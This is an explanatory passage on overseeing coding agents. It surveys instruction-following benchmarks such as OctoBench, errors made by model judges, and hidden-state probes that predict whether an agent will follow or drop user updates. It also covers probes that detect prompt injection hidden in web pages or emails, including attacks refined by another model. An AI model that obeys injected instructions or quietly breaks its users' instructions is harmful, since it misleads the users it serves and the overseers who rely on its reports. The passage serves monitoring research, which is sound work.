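*OCTOBENCH* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of checking to coding agents, using 217 tasks in 34 software environments, run under three harnesses (Claude Code, Kilo and Droid). Instructions come from the user, the project's rule files, stored notes, tool definitions and reminders that the harness adds without showing the user. An agent can break instructions and still produce a working program, so the researchers recorded every model request and tool call. In one sample judgement, an agent passes the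 check for explaining a file but fails the check for reading it first.

The checks came from the logs of a reference agent based on GPT-5.1, which ran each task 16 times. GPT-5.1 read the logs, proposed yes-or-no checks and merged them into one list per task, which people and a model then reviewed. This produced 7,098 checks, about 33 per task. Nearly four fifths concern required formats, styles and policies, and about an eighth test whether the agent wrote the required code. A check that depends on a condition that never arises in a run is left out of the score instead of being counted as a pass.

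An agent can follow most of its instructions and still rarely follow all of them. Eight models passed 80% to 86% of their checks on average, but passed every check in only 10% to 28% of runs. Claude Opus 4.5 was best on both measures. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Ding and colleagues don't report how many runs produced working code while breaking an instruction, so the 10% to 28% range isn't an estimate of how often that happens.

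The two sets of figures are also evidence that violations cluster. If Opus had passed each of 33 checks independently with a probability of 86%, it would have passed all of them in fewer than 1% of runs, but it did so in 28%. Its failures must have been concentrated in some runs, perhaps because some tasks were much harder than others. An overseer who finds one violation should look for more in the same run.

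Ding and colleagues also told four models exactly which checks they had failed and had them try again. The share of runs that passed every check rose from 38% to 46% for Opus and from 21% to 38% for ChatGLM-4.6. Some of this gain might have come from a second attempt alone, because the researchers had selected runs with failures. Even with this feedback, every model failed at least one check in more than half of its runs.

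A smaller set of tasks put contradictory instructions in two places. When the user's message contradicted a project file, the models followed the user in 67% to 96% of cases. A correction typed in the chat will therefore usually override a rule file, but the overseer shouldn't assume that it has.

### Errors by automated judges

Language models decided whether each OctoBench check had passed. On about 200 checks, two human experts agreed with each other 91% of the time and with the model judge 81.5% of the time on average. The sample contained similar numbers of passes and failures, so the judge's error rate may differ on ordinary runs, where most checks pass.

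Small error rates matter when a run has to pass every check. If a judge wrongly fails 3% of the checks that an agent has satisfied, a flawless run with 33 checks has a 37% chance of passing them all. Some checks are also faulty. In a human audit, over 95% were clear, based on explicit evidence and free of conflicts or duplicates, but a 5% fault rate would still mean one or two bad checks per task. The true share of fully compliant runs could therefore be noticeably higher than 10% to 28%, but it could also be lower, because a judge can miss violations.

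Yang reports a similar problem with lapsed instructions. The judge graded each reply on a five-point scale and made most of its mistakes at the lower intermediate grades. With 18 lapsed instructions to check, these mistakes alone caused 77.8% of replies to be rejected. Counting residue only at the top two grades reduced these rejections to zero but missed some partial residue.

An overseer can avoid judge errors wherever a program can do the check, such as comparing the billing folder with an earlier version. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) describes an agent that has to record a prediction before it acts. Ordinary code then compares the prediction with the result. The coding agent could predict "`billing/` will be unchanged" before it runs the formatter, and a wrong prediction would raise an alarm immediately. The overseer would still have to check that the prediction covers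 the update. A person or a model still has to judge whether the agent followed instructions about tone or clarity, and a person should review a sample of the passes as well as the failures.

### Reading the hidden state

A log shows an action only after the model has chosen it. Researchers have tried to get an earlier signal from the model's hidden state with a *probe*, a small classifier trained on those numbers. To train one, they run the model on many examples and save the hidden state at a fixed point, such as just before it starts to write. They label each example with what they want to detect, for instance whether the answer followed the instruction. Then they fit a weight for each number:

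z = w · h + b, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the hidden state, w the list of weights, b a constant and p the estimated probability that the label is "yes". The usual measure of accuracy is the AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a random "yes" example a higher score than a random "no" example. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

In *Do LLMs “know” internally when they follow instructions?* (2024), Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues trained probes to predict whether small models would follow simple instructions. The probes' AUROC was about 0.7 to 0.9 on new tasks with familiar kinds of instruction, but only about 0.50 to 0.56, close to guessing, on unfamiliar kinds. This is a serious limitation for checking updates, because users can send instructions of any kind. The signal also depended more on the prompt's wording than on the task's difficulty. *Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty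 Well in Instruction-Following?* (Heo et al., 2025) found that internal states helped somewhat in estimating whether a model had followed its instructions, but remained inadequate in complex cases.

Probes do better at predicting which of two known instructions a model will follow. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave models contradictory system and user instructions, such as one to answer in JSON and another to answer in plain prose. On Llama-3.1-8B, a probe of the hidden state predicted which instruction the model would follow with a balanced accuracy of 97% (the average of its accuracy on the two outcomes). A classifier given only the kind of conflict, the style of the two messages and which side gave which instruction reached 80%, so the hidden state added 17 points. The probe was apparently trained and tested on the same 41 kinds of conflict,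 all in single exchanges, so its performance on a new kind is unknown.

As with automatic readback checks, most alarms could still be false. If 2% of the agent's diagnostic actions were going to break the update, and the probe misclassified 3% of both violations and compliant actions, about 60% of its alarms would be false. That may be acceptable if an alarm only triggers a closer look at the action.

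### Detecting that an instruction has arrived

Other probes detect new instructions in the context, mainly to catch *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads. *Get my drift?* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2024) recorded the model's hidden state after the user's request and again after the model had processed a retrieved text. A probe trained on the difference detected inserted instructions with an AUROC of at least 0.99 on all six models. It worked about as well in a test that resembles a change of instructions, where the user asked for a translation into one language and the inserted instruction named another.

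But the signal was about as strong whether or not the model carried out the inserted instruction. For an overseer, such a probe would be better evidence that the instruction reached the model than that the model took it up. Abdelnabi and colleagues also treat genuine follow-up messages from the user separately, and suggest that these don't need a check.

In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) extended this to agents that work over many turns. They tested the probes on eight models, the largest with 2.8 trillion parameters, using attacks, task settings and system prompts that the probes hadn't seen in training. The AUROC was 0.93 to 0.98, but these figures are slightly optimistic because they picked each model's best layer using the same test data. Probes trained on few examples did well on familiar cases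 but worse on new ones, a sign that they had learned accidental features of the training set.

The probes still scored above 0.99 on the two models tested, even against attacks that another model had refined until they worked. A model's hidden state can clearly show that an instruction is present while the model does something else, which Dong and colleagues call a "knowledge–action gap". Detecting update 7 in the hidden state therefore wouldn't establish that the agent will obey it.

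### Which instruction is current

Dokme and Heck (2026), in *Lost with a Map*, come closest to testing probes on updates. They studied eight models in conversations about services such as bookings, where a user may change a detail partway through. Using 304 such changes, they trained probes to choose between the old and new values. The probes read the hidden state at the words where the user had given each value, and correctly identified the old value 87% to 90% of the time and the new value 89% to 94% of the time.

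An overseer needs to know which value the model treats as current when it acts. Just before the action, the probes identified the right value 48% to 58% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. More complex probes did no better in a related test. The models may still hold this information in a form that these probes can't detect, because three of the larger models chose the right value in 76% to 82% of the cases that the probe got wrong.

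Dokme and Heck also found that old values keep influencing the model. When a model had used an outdated value, they blocked its attention to the words where the user had first given that value. This corrected 17 of 28 errors in Qwen-7B and 47 of 121 in Llama-8B, while blocking attention to other text corrected 7% to 11%. This is good evidence that models sometimes fail to take up a new instruction because the old one is still in the context. It also fits Huang and colleagues' finding that removing the old conversation helped coding agents.

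These were short service conversations, and none of the studies tested a probe on a user's update during a long agent run. The trace of an early instruction would also be fainter in such a run, since Xiang found that it fades from the hidden state as text accumulates. *Goal-Drift Probes* followed an agent through many steps of simulated household tasks. Its probes predicted failure three steps ahead with an AUROC of 0.99, which fell to 0.88 to 0.91 on separately collected runs. But the instructions never changed, and an agent can fail a household task without losing track of its goal.

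### Access to the model

All of these methods need the model's hidden states. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can record them, but the provider of a closed model normally gives customers only text. The provider could run a probe and pass on the score, but customers would then have to trust the provider's tests of the probe.

Dong and colleagues tried a way around this by feeding other agents' logs to Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and applying a probe to its hidden states. The probe detected injected instructions about as well as probes on the agents' own models. This works because the injected instruction is in the text, where any capable model can read it. Uptake, however, depends on what the agent's own model will do next. A second model reading the same log could detect that update 7 is missing from a summary, but it has no access to the hidden state from which the agent will choose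 its next command.
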